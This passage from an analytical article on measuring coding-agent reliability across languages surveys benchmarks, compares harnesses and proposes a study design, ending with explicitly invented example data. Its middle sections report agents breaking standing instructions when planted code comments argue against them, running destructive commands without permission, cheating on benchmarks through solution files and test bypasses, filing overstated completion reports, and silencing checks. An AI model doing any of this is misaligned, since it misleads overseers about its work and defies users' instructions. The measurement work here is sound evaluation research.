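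A project's age could raise or lower scores. Among the projects in LoLBench, OpenTofu, written in Go, has been on GitHub for about three years, and the Rust compiler for about sixteen. An older project may contain more past decisions that constrain new changes, but a model may also have been trained on more of its code and discussions.

Language rankings can change even when the projects stay the same. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code write each project twice, once from a description alone and once with the original's file structure and interfaces added. With the structure, the number of projects that passed every test rose from 2 to 7 of 12 in Go but fell from 4 to 2 of 11 in Java. These counts are small, but the choice of projects can't explain the reversal. Rankings also depend on whether they measure successful builds or passed tests. From the description alone, 12 of the 13 Python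 projects built successfully, the highest share of any language, but only one passed all its tests, the lowest share. Python checks little before a program runs, so a successful build is weaker evidence that the code works than it is in Java or C++.

### Two languages in one working repository

Records from everyday development avoid some of these problems because one project can contain several languages under the same rules. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers eight weeks of work on a company's internal AI platform, which has server programs in Python and web interfaces in TypeScript. One developer, the paper's first author, used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for four weeks, then OpenCode with GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 for the next four. The GLM models were somewhat weaker and ran on the company's own hardware in compressed versions published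 by third parties.

The researchers counted what share of commits, or saved sets of changes, were fixes. They assigned each commit to the language that dominated its files:

| Language | Fixes with Claude Opus | Fixes with GLM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 38.4 points |
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 21.6 points |

A commit counts as a fix if its message contains "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". Taken literally, this rule also matches words such as "prefix" and "dispatch". A bigger problem is that the share of fixes depends on how the developer divides up the work, so it is not a drift rate. If someone adds a feature in one commit and repairs it in three more, 75% of the commits are fixes, but putting the same repairs into one commit would lower the share to 50%. The share also doesn't show what caused a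 fault. In the Claude period, 47 of the 113 fixes across all languages concerned tests and the systems that run them, and much of that work was maintenance rather than repair of the agent's mistakes.

Peng, Lin and Lee also warn that the model, the harness and the compression all changed at once, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. The increase was large in both languages, and Python had the higher share of fixes in both periods. The researchers suggest that TypeScript's compiler exposes mistakes while the agent is still working, so the agent repairs them before they need a separate commit. This is plausible, but the team also ran the type checker mypy on its Python code before every push. And only 20 of the 275 fixes in the GLM period concerned syntax or types, while 196 concerned the program's logic, where a type checker is less likely to help.

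The researchers say that the gaps between Python and TypeScript within each period are not individually significant. This is clearly right for the Claude period. For the GLM period, the gap would be highly significant in a standard test on the published counts if the commits were independent. They probably weren't, because about 70% of all commits in that period belonged to runs of three or more fixes in a row, so a single problem could add many commits to one language's total. The larger increase in Python is uncertain even if every commit is treated as independent. The 95% interval for the extra 17 points then runs from about −4 to 37, although comparing odds instead of percentages makes the difference look somewhat clearer.

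Records like these include faults that benchmarks rarely reproduce. In one case, GLM wrote a Python program that was meant to contact another service inside the company's network, but the program picked up proxy settings from its environment and sent the traffic outside. No compiler or type checker would have caught this. However, the fault occurred in server software, which in this project was written in Python. The two languages were used for different work, with access rules in the Python server and menus in the TypeScript interface, so a difference in fixes could come from the kind of work as easily as from the language.

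## Broken instructions, cheating and false reports

A Python program that sends a company's internal traffic outside its network can still pass every test of its features, and a drift rate would count that stage as a success. Suppose two agents each pass 95 of 100 stages, but one breaks a standing instruction in 20 of the stages it passes. Both have a 5% failure rate, but the agent that broke the instruction did acceptable work in only 75 stages. To detect the difference, testers have to examine the code, the command log and the agent's own account of its work, as well as the test results.

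### An instruction that stays in view

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tests whether agents keep to a standing instruction while they build features. The researchers put the instruction in a file that the OpenCode harness adds to the system prompt, the general instructions sent with every call to the model, so the agent can't lose it as the history grows. Each run had 12 feature requests in random order. The researchers ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 ten times each in each of 12 conditions, for 360 runs in total. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments arguing against the instruction, which ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a critical breach.

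Each instruction favoured one value over another, and the researchers tested both directions. For example, one instruction told the agent to export full user records, under an agreement that allowed this, while its mirror image told the agent to anonymize them. A program then searched the new code for the setting the agent had chosen. These are the results with the comments in place:

| Standing instruction | Comments argued for | Violations |
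|---|---|---|
| Export full user records | Privacy | Nearly complete for GPT-5 mini, many for Haiku 4.5 |
| Anonymize user records | Usefulness of the data | Many for Grok Code Fast 1, almost none for the others |
| Write test passwords into the code | Security | Rising over the run for GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 |
| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Few |
| Reuse an earlier login check | Security | 100% by the ninth request for GPT-5 mini, few for the others |
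| Repeat the login check each time | Speed | Few |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned instructions that conflicted with privacy or security much more readily than instructions that protected privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite with user records, and told the user that it was exporting them without anonymization. A violation in this count isn't always harmful. Many security teams would approve of an agent that disobeys an instruction to write passwords into code. But this tendency is also a weakness, because anyone who can add a comment to the project could invent a security concern to make the agent disobey a legitimate instruction.

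The hostile comments had a large effect. With the instruction to export full records, they took GPT-5 mini from no violations to almost constant violations. The effect of a longer context is harder to isolate because, by the ninth request, the agent had also read more of these comments. The requests came in random order, so later ones were no more difficult. Even without comments, violations of the password instruction rose over time for GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1. However, a second model that looked for deliberate violations didn't confirm these violations, so the agents may just have followed the instruction badly.

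All three are small models from 2025. Each condition had only ten runs, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Even ten violations in ten runs could come from a true rate as low as about 70%.

### Departures from instructions in everyday use

Most projects don't contain comments written to mislead an agent, so records of ordinary use give a better idea of how often agents depart from instructions. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify about 42,800 recorded runs of coding agents at Meta. The model flagged misbehaviour in 29.2% of them. In 15.95% the agent didn't follow its instructions, and in 6.62% it made changes nobody had requested. *Wink* calls these two problems "specification drift". The other categories were loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly.

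The 15.95% includes agents that left out a detail or explained too much, so it is not a rate of safety violations. The researchers accepted a classifier if at least 80% of its flags were right. At 80%, about three of the 16 percentage points would be false alarms, and an unknown number of real cases would be missing. The rate was 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got stuck in loops more often.

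The Wink system watches a run in the background and inserts a correction when it detects a problem. In one case, the user had asked for a particular review tool, but the agent read the changes by hand until a correction sent it back to the tool. A model that read the 15 steps after each correction judged that 88% of runs with a single correction for specification drift had recovered. This figure probably overstates the recovery rate, because an agent that misbehaved again could receive a second correction, which would remove its run from the group. A 15-day trial in which half of the traffic received no corrections provides stronger evidence. Corrections significantly reduced tool failures, token use and interventions by engineers, but these outcomes don't directly measure broken instructions.

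Developers' complaints show which problems they notice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent, drawn from 20,574 sessions. The most common problem, present in 38.33% of these episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In one, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. In more serious cases, agents ran destructive commands without permission. About nine in ten episodes led to extra work or lost trust for the developer rather than irreversible damage.

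The 38.33% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. Broken constraints made up a growing share of complaints over time, but complaints as a whole became less common, so violations may still have become less common too. The data don't include violations that nobody noticed.

### Shortcuts past the tests

An agent cheats when it gets a good score in a way the task doesn't allow. Desai and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs by having a language model read each record and score how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as reading a solution file or probing the hidden tests. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none earned credit.

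Without those defences, the scores could have been very misleading. Desai and colleagues found a bypass in 26.0% of GPT-5.5's submissions, 22.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's, with 200 runs for each model. GPT-5.5's honest pass rate was below 30%, so its score would have at least nearly doubled if every bypass had worked.

The harness also seems to matter. Among the failures that the researchers analysed in detail, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in the Terminus 2 harness but 24% in Codex. The Terminus 2 figure is based on only 42 failures. All the rates are lower bounds, because the audit can't detect shortcuts that leave no trace. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that the tool it used to search evaluation records may have missed some successful cheating, though people confirmed every case that NIST reports.

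Newer models vary even more. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

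Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would cheat at least once in 50 opportunities about a third of the time. At 4.1%, it would do so 88% of the time. But these rates come from test scenarios that offer a loophole, which aren't a sample of ordinary work, so they don't estimate the chance of cheating per stage.

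Cheating rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of any model, at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next best, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. CheatBench covers shortcuts such as finding an answer key or copying a competitor's work, so the two tests may give agents different opportunities to cheat.

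### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Cheating can change a measure of reliability by more than any plausible difference between languages. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its standard harness. METR counted a run as cheating if the agent exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. It then estimated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

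| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks, completes six honestly, fails six and cheats on the other eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those runs out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The way cheating was scored had a larger effect on METR's tasks because so few of them are long. The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 are 16 hours or longer. If an agent appears to succeed on most of those, the fitted curve has to extend far beyond the tested range before it falls to 50%.

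Leaving out the runs with cheating could make an agent look more reliable than it is, because it may well cheat most on tasks that it can't do honestly. In METR's case, leaving them out also meant having no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is the right choice for measuring reliability, because an agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the requested work. But it can underestimate capability, since the agent might have been able to finish the task without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A time horizon for such a model should be reported with the cheating rate and the scoring rule.

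### Commit messages and what the commits changed

False reports are a separate problem, because an agent can misdescribe work it did honestly and well. *The drift-rate scoreboard* (2026) compares agents' commit messages with the files those commits changed. In June 2026 it covered 3,000 commits by agents in 12 popular public projects. A program found a checkable claim, such as "fix the race" or "add tests", in 1,715 of the messages. For 21 of them, or 1.2%, the commit's own changes didn't support the claim.

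Most of those 21 cases were not false claims in any serious sense. The scoreboard's author read them all and classified them:

- nine described edits to documentation in words that suggested a change to the program
- five made claims about tests in commits that deleted more test lines than they added, where the deletion was plausibly the work itself
- four came from the program misreading the word "test"
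- three claimed a fix in a commit that changed nothing

The last group makes up 0.17% of the claims. An earlier version of the program gave an overall rate of 5.1%, which fell mostly because of corrections to the program.

The scoreboard's "drift rate" has almost nothing in common with the probability that a correct run fails its next stage. Suppose an agent changes the cancellation code in the booking service and writes "fix cancelled rooms staying blocked". The scoreboard counts this claim as supported because the commit changes program files, even if every cancelled room stays blocked. A low drift rate is therefore not evidence that the code is correct.

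*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a similar rate for whole pull requests. The description was highly inconsistent with the code in 1.7% of them, and those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge.

### Reports of finished work

Errors are much more common in what agents tell their users. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the full record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. In another, an agent reported that a new version was running well, but the successful health check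 came from the previous version.

The gap between 1.2% and 37% arises partly because one figure counts claims and the other counts reports, but that can't explain all of it. Judging by the published accuracy of an automatic detector the researchers tried on these reports, about one in five checkable claims was unfaithful. Yang, He and colleagues also applied a stricter test, asking whether the record supported everything a claim implied. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place would have easily passed the scoreboard's check. Also, the scoreboard's projects are established ones in which people review the code.

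Of 339 unfaithful claims that users challenged and agents then admitted, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. These claims often came with real edits and passing tests, so a test result can't prove that a report is true.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, all small enough to fit in the model's context window, and to state how they had covered them. A file counted as covered if the agent read even one line of it. Agents still missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

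The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The tasks also involve reviewing files rather than writing code, so the rates may not carry over to long programming tasks.

An agent's false claim that it has finished also affects later stages if nobody checks it. In the chains of 20 requests, agents submitted work when they believed it was finished, and 16% to 34% of requests failed their hidden tests, depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta found that the next request was about twice as likely to fail when it started from broken code. Review by another agent didn't solve the problem, since the ten models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. A plain message that verification had failed, with one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

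### Ways to silence a check

When a compiler or type checker objects, an agent can fix the fault or make the objection disappear. Suppose the booking service looks up a room by name, and the result may be empty because no such room exists. Each of these lines gets past the checks without handling that case:

| Language | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `room.reserve(slot)  # type: ignore` | The type checker ignores errors on this line |
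| TypeScript | `(room as any).reserve(slot)` | The compiler stops checking the type of `room` |
| Rust | `room.unwrap().reserve(slot)` | The program assumes that a room exists and stops if it doesn't |

All three fail only when the room doesn't exist, so an agent that writes such a line can pass its current stage and cause a failure in a later one. Rust's `unsafe` is a different kind of exception. It allows operations that the compiler can't verify, such as reading memory through a raw pointer, and a mistake there may corrupt data instead of stopping the program. One of the defects Wynter planted broke a project's written ban on unsafe code in one directory.

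Counting these markers would be a poor way to rank languages by safety. Many uses are legitimate, as when a Rust program needs `unsafe` to call a library written in C. Plain Python has no type checker to silence, so a project may have no `type: ignore` comments because nothing checked its types. A strict compiler reports more problems, which gives an agent more chances to suppress them, but to do so the agent has to leave a marker that a reviewer can search for.

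Agents can delete or weaken tests in any language. Counting deleted lines isn't enough to tell whether an agent did something wrong, because in the five test claims on the commit scoreboard, removing the tests was plausibly what the agents were supposed to do. A tester also has to know whether the deleted test still checked something the software should do.

None of the studies discussed so far counts `type: ignore`, `any`, `unsafe` or `unwrap` in code written by agents, or compares safety violations on the same tasks in different languages. SWE-Marathon's results can't be used for that comparison, because its projects differ from one language to another and agents cheated mostly in projects that recreate existing software.

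## What a fair comparison between languages requires

No experiment so far has combined running the same long tasks in several languages, varying the checks, and testing each stage separately. A study that did all three could show whether agents drift faster in one language and partly explain why. Suppose researchers want to compare Python with Rust on projects like the booking service, each of which grows through 20 change requests. Every choice they make in designing the study can create or hide a difference between the languages.

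### Two questions

A fair comparison of drift rates between languages depends on what the comparison is for. A team choosing a language for a new service wants to know how an agent will do with each language's usual tools, which means Rust with its compiler and, in many projects, Python without a type checker. A researcher who wants to know whether Rust itself is harder for agents has to give the agent equivalent checks in each language. The two comparisons can give opposite results, because a good compiler may more than make up for a harder language.

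The group can address both questions by running each language with and without full messages from a static checker after every edit. The checker is the compiler in Rust and mypy in Python. To withhold the messages, the harness can skip mypy in Python, but in Rust it has to run the compiler and report only that the build failed. This puts Rust at a disadvantage, since the agent has to satisfy a strict compiler without being told what is wrong. Giving both languages full messages is fairer, though mypy and the Rust compiler don't detect the same errors.

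In all four conditions, the agent also sees the same tests, which cover about half of the requirements. If the visible tests covered everything, as in the long web-server sessions, static checks would add little.

Nobody can hold training exposure fixed without training a new model. Training data presumably contains far more Python than Rust, so any measured difference between the languages includes the effect of that imbalance. The difference is still real for the model tested, and a team using that model can act on it, but it isn't evidence that Rust's design causes drift. The effect of check messages within one language is easier to interpret, because the model's exposure to the language is the same with and without them. Repeating the study on several generations of models would also help, because if the gap shrinks while the languages stay the same, their design can't be the whole explanation.

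### One model, two harnesses

The model version, reasoning settings, prompt and budget must be the same in both languages. Some providers don't offer a fixed version of a model, in which case Jarmak advises recording the dates of the runs and treating reruns as possibly affected by changes to the model.

The harness must be the same too, but published comparisons often neglect this. On one benchmark, *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares four models in Claude Code with others in OpenHands. How much this matters is disputed. Sobal and colleagues found that, with retries and detailed test reports, GLM-5 passed an average of 57.0 turns in OpenCode but 15.1 in Mini-SWE, where Qwen3.5-122B came out ahead with 33.1.

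In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents' attempts at the same 500 Python issues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by as much as 51.5 points. Changing the harness moved it by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, so a large model effect is unsurprising. Each agent attempted each issue only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

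Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured that element of chance by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in three harnesses. On the 45 hardest issues, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating the run. A few pairings of model and harness stood out. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of issues, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest ones.

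These results are compatible with the large gap for GLM-5, partly because small differences add up over a long session. If the drift rate was constant, GLM-5's averages imply that it was about 1.2% per turn in OpenCode and 6.2% in Mini-SWE. This five-point difference would be unremarkable on single issues, but here it made the average session nearly four times as long in OpenCode as in Mini-SWE.

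Long sessions also fill the context window, which is when the harness does the most work. *Same Model, Different Harness* compared two configurations of one harness on 169 issues, one that kept the whole history and one that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the first solved 43 issues and the second solved 72. With 262,144 tokens, they solved 102 and 101. Finally, GLM-5 is weaker than the best closed models, for which the harness made the least difference on single issues. It is unknown whether the harness matters as little for those models over a hundred turns.

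A harness can also favour one language. If compiler messages fill the context faster in Rust, a harness that handles a full context badly will make Rust look worse than it is. OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come partly from responses that hit the output length limit, because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue them. Responses in a language that needs longer programs would hit that limit more often.

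A very simple harness doesn't avoid the problem. *ProgramBench* (2026) uses mini-SWE-agent because it gives every model only a command line, with no special tools that might suit some models better. But its standard version doesn't shorten the history, and in one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, the history overflowed the context window on 11 of 45 tasks. The group should therefore use two harnesses that manage context differently and run every condition in both. If Rust does worse in only one of them, the cause is probably how that harness handles Rust.

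Token use depends on the harness even more than success rate does. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A claim such as "Rust takes 30% more tokens" therefore needs to include which harness was used.

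### Toolchains, memory and time

Each language needs a fixed version of its toolchain, installed and working before the agent starts. Wu and colleagues gave agents working configurations for the Rust and OCaml build systems, along with the exact commands for building and running a program. This keeps set-up work, which an agent does only once per project, from being counted as part of the difficulty of writing in the language.

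The agent also needs libraries, but open internet access could let it copy an existing solution. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. For the booking service, the group could provide a local copy of each language's common packages, including at least one established package each for handling web requests, storing data and checking input.

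Memory limits can change what a benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced this to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. With no limit, infrastructure errors fell to 0.5% and the score was six points higher than at the strictest setting. Above the threefold allowance, agents could succeed with approaches that tighter limits had made impossible, such as installing large packages.

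On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. But even a small effect can distort a comparison between languages if it falls mainly on one of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes tests that allowed 12 GB of memory for tasks in nine languages and 4 GB for Python tasks, on the grounds that compiled languages need more. Wu and colleagues limited each container (an isolated test environment) to 256 MB in all four languages. That may be enough for a short contest program, but compiling a Rust web server with its libraries can take far more. With a 256 MB limit, many Rust runs could end during a build while Python runs continued.

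Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the task. For a language comparison, the higher limit should be well above the most memory that any reference solution needs to build and run in either language. The group should also count the runs that reach this limit in each language. If more than a few do, the limit is affecting the comparison.

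Equal time limits can be just as unfair. Suppose an agent has ten minutes per request and spends one minute writing each attempt. It can make nine attempts if a build takes 5 seconds, but only four if a build takes 90 seconds. A limit on each command is worse. *ProgramBench* stops any command after three minutes, so a four-minute build never finishes unless the agent runs it in the background. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the limits on memory and time raised Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly on a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out.

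The group should instead set the same token and attempt limits for both languages, and a time limit so high that runs almost never reach it. It can then report the time taken as one of the results, so that teams that care about waiting for builds still get that information, but slow builds don't cause stages to fail.

Some runs will still end early, and the rule for grading or excluding them must be the same in every condition. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by an outside service but grades those in which the agent itself used up the memory. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model servers were sometimes busier, though it didn't measure this formally. Running the conditions in random order prevents the time of day from affecting only the Rust runs.

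### The same specification and tests

A specification for several languages should describe only what the program does, not its internal design. For the booking service, it would list the requests, the replies and the rules about rooms and times, without naming any class or function. Hidden tests then send requests to the running program.

Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show in *RepoMod-Bench* that this can work for real software. They turned the existing tests of 21 programs with command-line or HTTP interfaces into 11,616 tests that use only those interfaces. They removed any test that depended on a program's internals. The original program had to pass every remaining test, and they also ran the tests on any existing version in another language. An agent then had to rewrite each program in a different language.

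*RepoMod-Bench* can't rank languages, because agents rewrite each program in only one new language. Having them rewrite it in several would fix that, but the comparison could still favor some languages, because the agent can read the original code and a C program may be easier to turn into Rust than into Python. Giving the agent a written specification instead of the original code avoids this.

Each scenario also needs a reference solution in both languages at every stage. These solutions help find tests that are unfair to a language. If the group later added JavaScript, for example, a test with a very large booking number could fail a sensible program, because ordinary JavaScript numbers can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. The solutions also provide the reference states needed to test stages separately and calculate the horizon residual. The two sets must be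 equally good, because if an expert wrote the Rust solutions and a beginner wrote the Python ones, later Python stages would start from worse code.

Sixty scenarios of 20 requests each, in two languages, require 2,400 reference states, and producing them is probably the most work in preparing the study. Another model could write drafts, but an experienced developer in each language should review them. The model under test shouldn't write them, because code in its own style might be easier for it to extend.

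### When the grader is wrong

The grader can do more damage than almost any other part of the study. Peng and colleagues took their figures for how often judges disagree with tests (1.4% for purpose-written tests and 32.4% for inherited ones) from *DeepSWE*, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues. Some of those disagreements may be the judge's mistakes, but suppose the tests wrongly fail correct work at these rates. If the true drift rate is h and the tests wrongly fail a correct stage with probability e, the measured rate is

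h + (1 − h) × e

Suppose the true drift rates are 4.0% in Python and 5.2% in Rust, a ratio of 1.3:

| Correct stages wrongly failed | Measured in Python | Measured in Rust | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 5.2% | 1.30 |
| 1.4% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 1.22 |
| 32.4% | 35.1% | 35.9% | 1.02 |

At the higher error rate, the difference between the languages nearly disappears. Test errors that affect only one language can also create a false difference. If the true drift rate is 4.0% in both languages, and the tests wrongly fail 1.4% of correct stages in Rust but none in Python, Rust's drift rate will appear to be 1.34 times Python's.

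Even a 1.4% rate of false failures accounts for a quarter of all recorded failures when the true drift rate is 4.0%. People who know both languages should therefore check every recorded failure, which is feasible because each run has at most one. They should also check a random sample of the passes, since tests can miss real faults. They shouldn't know a case's test result when they check it.

### A regression for the drift rate

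The regression uses one row of data for each stage that a run attempted, with the scenario, the stage number, the condition and whether the run failed there. A run that fails at stage 7 contributes seven rows, and one that completes all 20 stages contributes 20. Censored runs therefore need no special treatment. The group can then fit this model of the drift rate h:

log(−log(1 − h)) = a(stage) + b × Rust + c × Checks + d × Rust × Checks + u(scenario)

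"Rust" is 1 for runs in Rust and 0 for runs in Python. "Checks" is 1 if the agent sees the static checker's messages and 0 if it doesn't. The term a(stage) lets the drift rate rise or fall along the task. The random effect u(scenario) allows some scenarios to be harder than others in every condition. Without it, the drift rate would seem to fall as the task went on, because the easy scenarios survive longest.

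The double logarithm looks awkward, but it turns the coefficients into ratios. When h is small, −log(1 − h) is almost equal to h (at 5%, it is 5.1%), so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives roughly the ratio between two drift rates. Combining the coefficients gives a ratio for each question about the languages:

| Comparison | Drift-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Rust with messages against plain Python | exp(b + c + d) |
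| Both languages with messages | exp(b + d) |
| Neither language with messages | exp(b) |

The interaction d shows whether the messages help more in one language than in the other. If d is negative, the messages reduce drift more in Rust.

The model should also let the language effect vary between scenarios. A scenario full of optional values may suit Rust, while one with many changes to the data format may suit Python. If the effect is fixed across scenarios, a few that happen to favour one language will count as stronger evidence than they are. Comparing the first few stages separately also helps, because by stage 15 different scenarios may have dropped out for each language.

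The drift rate isn't enough by itself, so the group should also report the horizon residual, the cost and how often the agent breaks instructions in each condition. It should fix the main comparison, the stages and the checkpoints before the runs begin, because with this many results, at least one is likely to look significant by chance.

### How many failures are enough

The precision of a drift-rate ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, however many stages the agents pass. With d1 failures in one language and d2 in the other, the variance of the ratio's logarithm is about 1/d1 + 1/d2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio R at the usual 5% significance level, its logarithm must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% power. With d failures in each language, the requirement is

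d = 2 × 2.8² / (log R)²

| True ratio of drift rates | Failures needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 470 |
| 1.3 | about 228 |
| 1.5 | about 95 |
| 2.0 | about 33 |
| 2.4 | about 20 |

With 20 scenarios and one run of each, a model can fail at most 20 times in a language. An unpaired comparison of that size would reliably detect a ratio between drift rates of about 2.4 or more, but much smaller ratios matter. At drift rates of 4.0% and 5.2%, a ratio of 1.3, an agent would complete all 20 requests in 44% of runs in one language and 34% in the other.

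At those rates, the group needs roughly 380 runs of 20 stages per language to observe about 228 failures in each. Better agents fail less often, so studying them takes more stages. At 2.8%, Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, 228 failures would take about 8,100 attempted stages.

A fair comparison needs repeated runs because the same agent can get different results on the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, across 60,000 runs, an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted. Jarmak describes a smaller case in which one configuration led another by 0.054. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035, and the two configurations no longer differed on the task that had produced most of the original lead.

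The calculation above assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. If each language had its own scenarios, chance differences in their difficulty would add to the uncertainty, and the group would need more failures. Running the same scenarios in both languages avoids this. Suppose the group compares the number of stages passed. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference over n scenarios as

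(variance in Python + variance in Rust − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance is positive if scenarios that are hard in Python also tend to be hard in Rust. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with unrelated scenarios, so the group needs half as many scenarios for the same precision. If difficulty in one language is uncorrelated with difficulty in the other, pairing does not reduce the variance.

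Pairing can't remove random variation in when a run fails, or real differences in which scenarios suit which language. Running the same scenarios more times doesn't reduce those differences either. If the logarithm of the language effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between scenarios, the smallest ratio the group could reliably detect with 228 failures per language would be about 1.38 with 20 scenarios and 1.33 with 60. Adding scenarios is therefore better than repeating a few of them many times, though each new scenario needs its own reference solutions.

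Jarmak also warns that a pair is valid only if both sides receive the same task in the same state. A comparison between two languages can only partly meet this condition. The specification, requests and tests can be the same, but after the first request the agent is working on different code in each language.

### A worked example with invented data

All the numbers in this example are invented. The group uses one harness and runs 60 scenarios, each with 20 requests, five times in each of four conditions, for 300 runs per condition. It also tests each stage separately five times, starting from a reference state. One standing instruction forbids writing customers' e-mail addresses to the logs, and the group counts how often that instruction applied.

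| Invented result | Plain Python | Python with mypy | Rust, messages hidden | Rust, full messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages attempted | 3,550 | 4,000 | 2,833 | 3,840 |
| Failures | 213 | 180 | 255 | 192 |
| Drift rate | 6.0% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Runs completed | 29% | 40% | 15% | 36% |
| Completion predicted from separate stages | 41% | 45% | 22% | 39% |
| Cost per stage attempted | $0.30 | $0.42 | $0.50 | $0.45 |
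| Instruction broken / occasions | 30 / 1,000 | 36 / 1,130 | 44 / 800 | 63 / 1,050 |

The drift-rate ratios follow from the totals. The intervals treat failures as independent, so the full regression would give somewhat different ones.

| Rust compared with Python | Drift-rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tools (full messages against plain Python) | 0.83 | 0.69 to 1.01 |
| Both with full messages | 1.11 | 0.91 to 1.36 |
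| Neither with messages | 1.50 | 1.25 to 1.80 |

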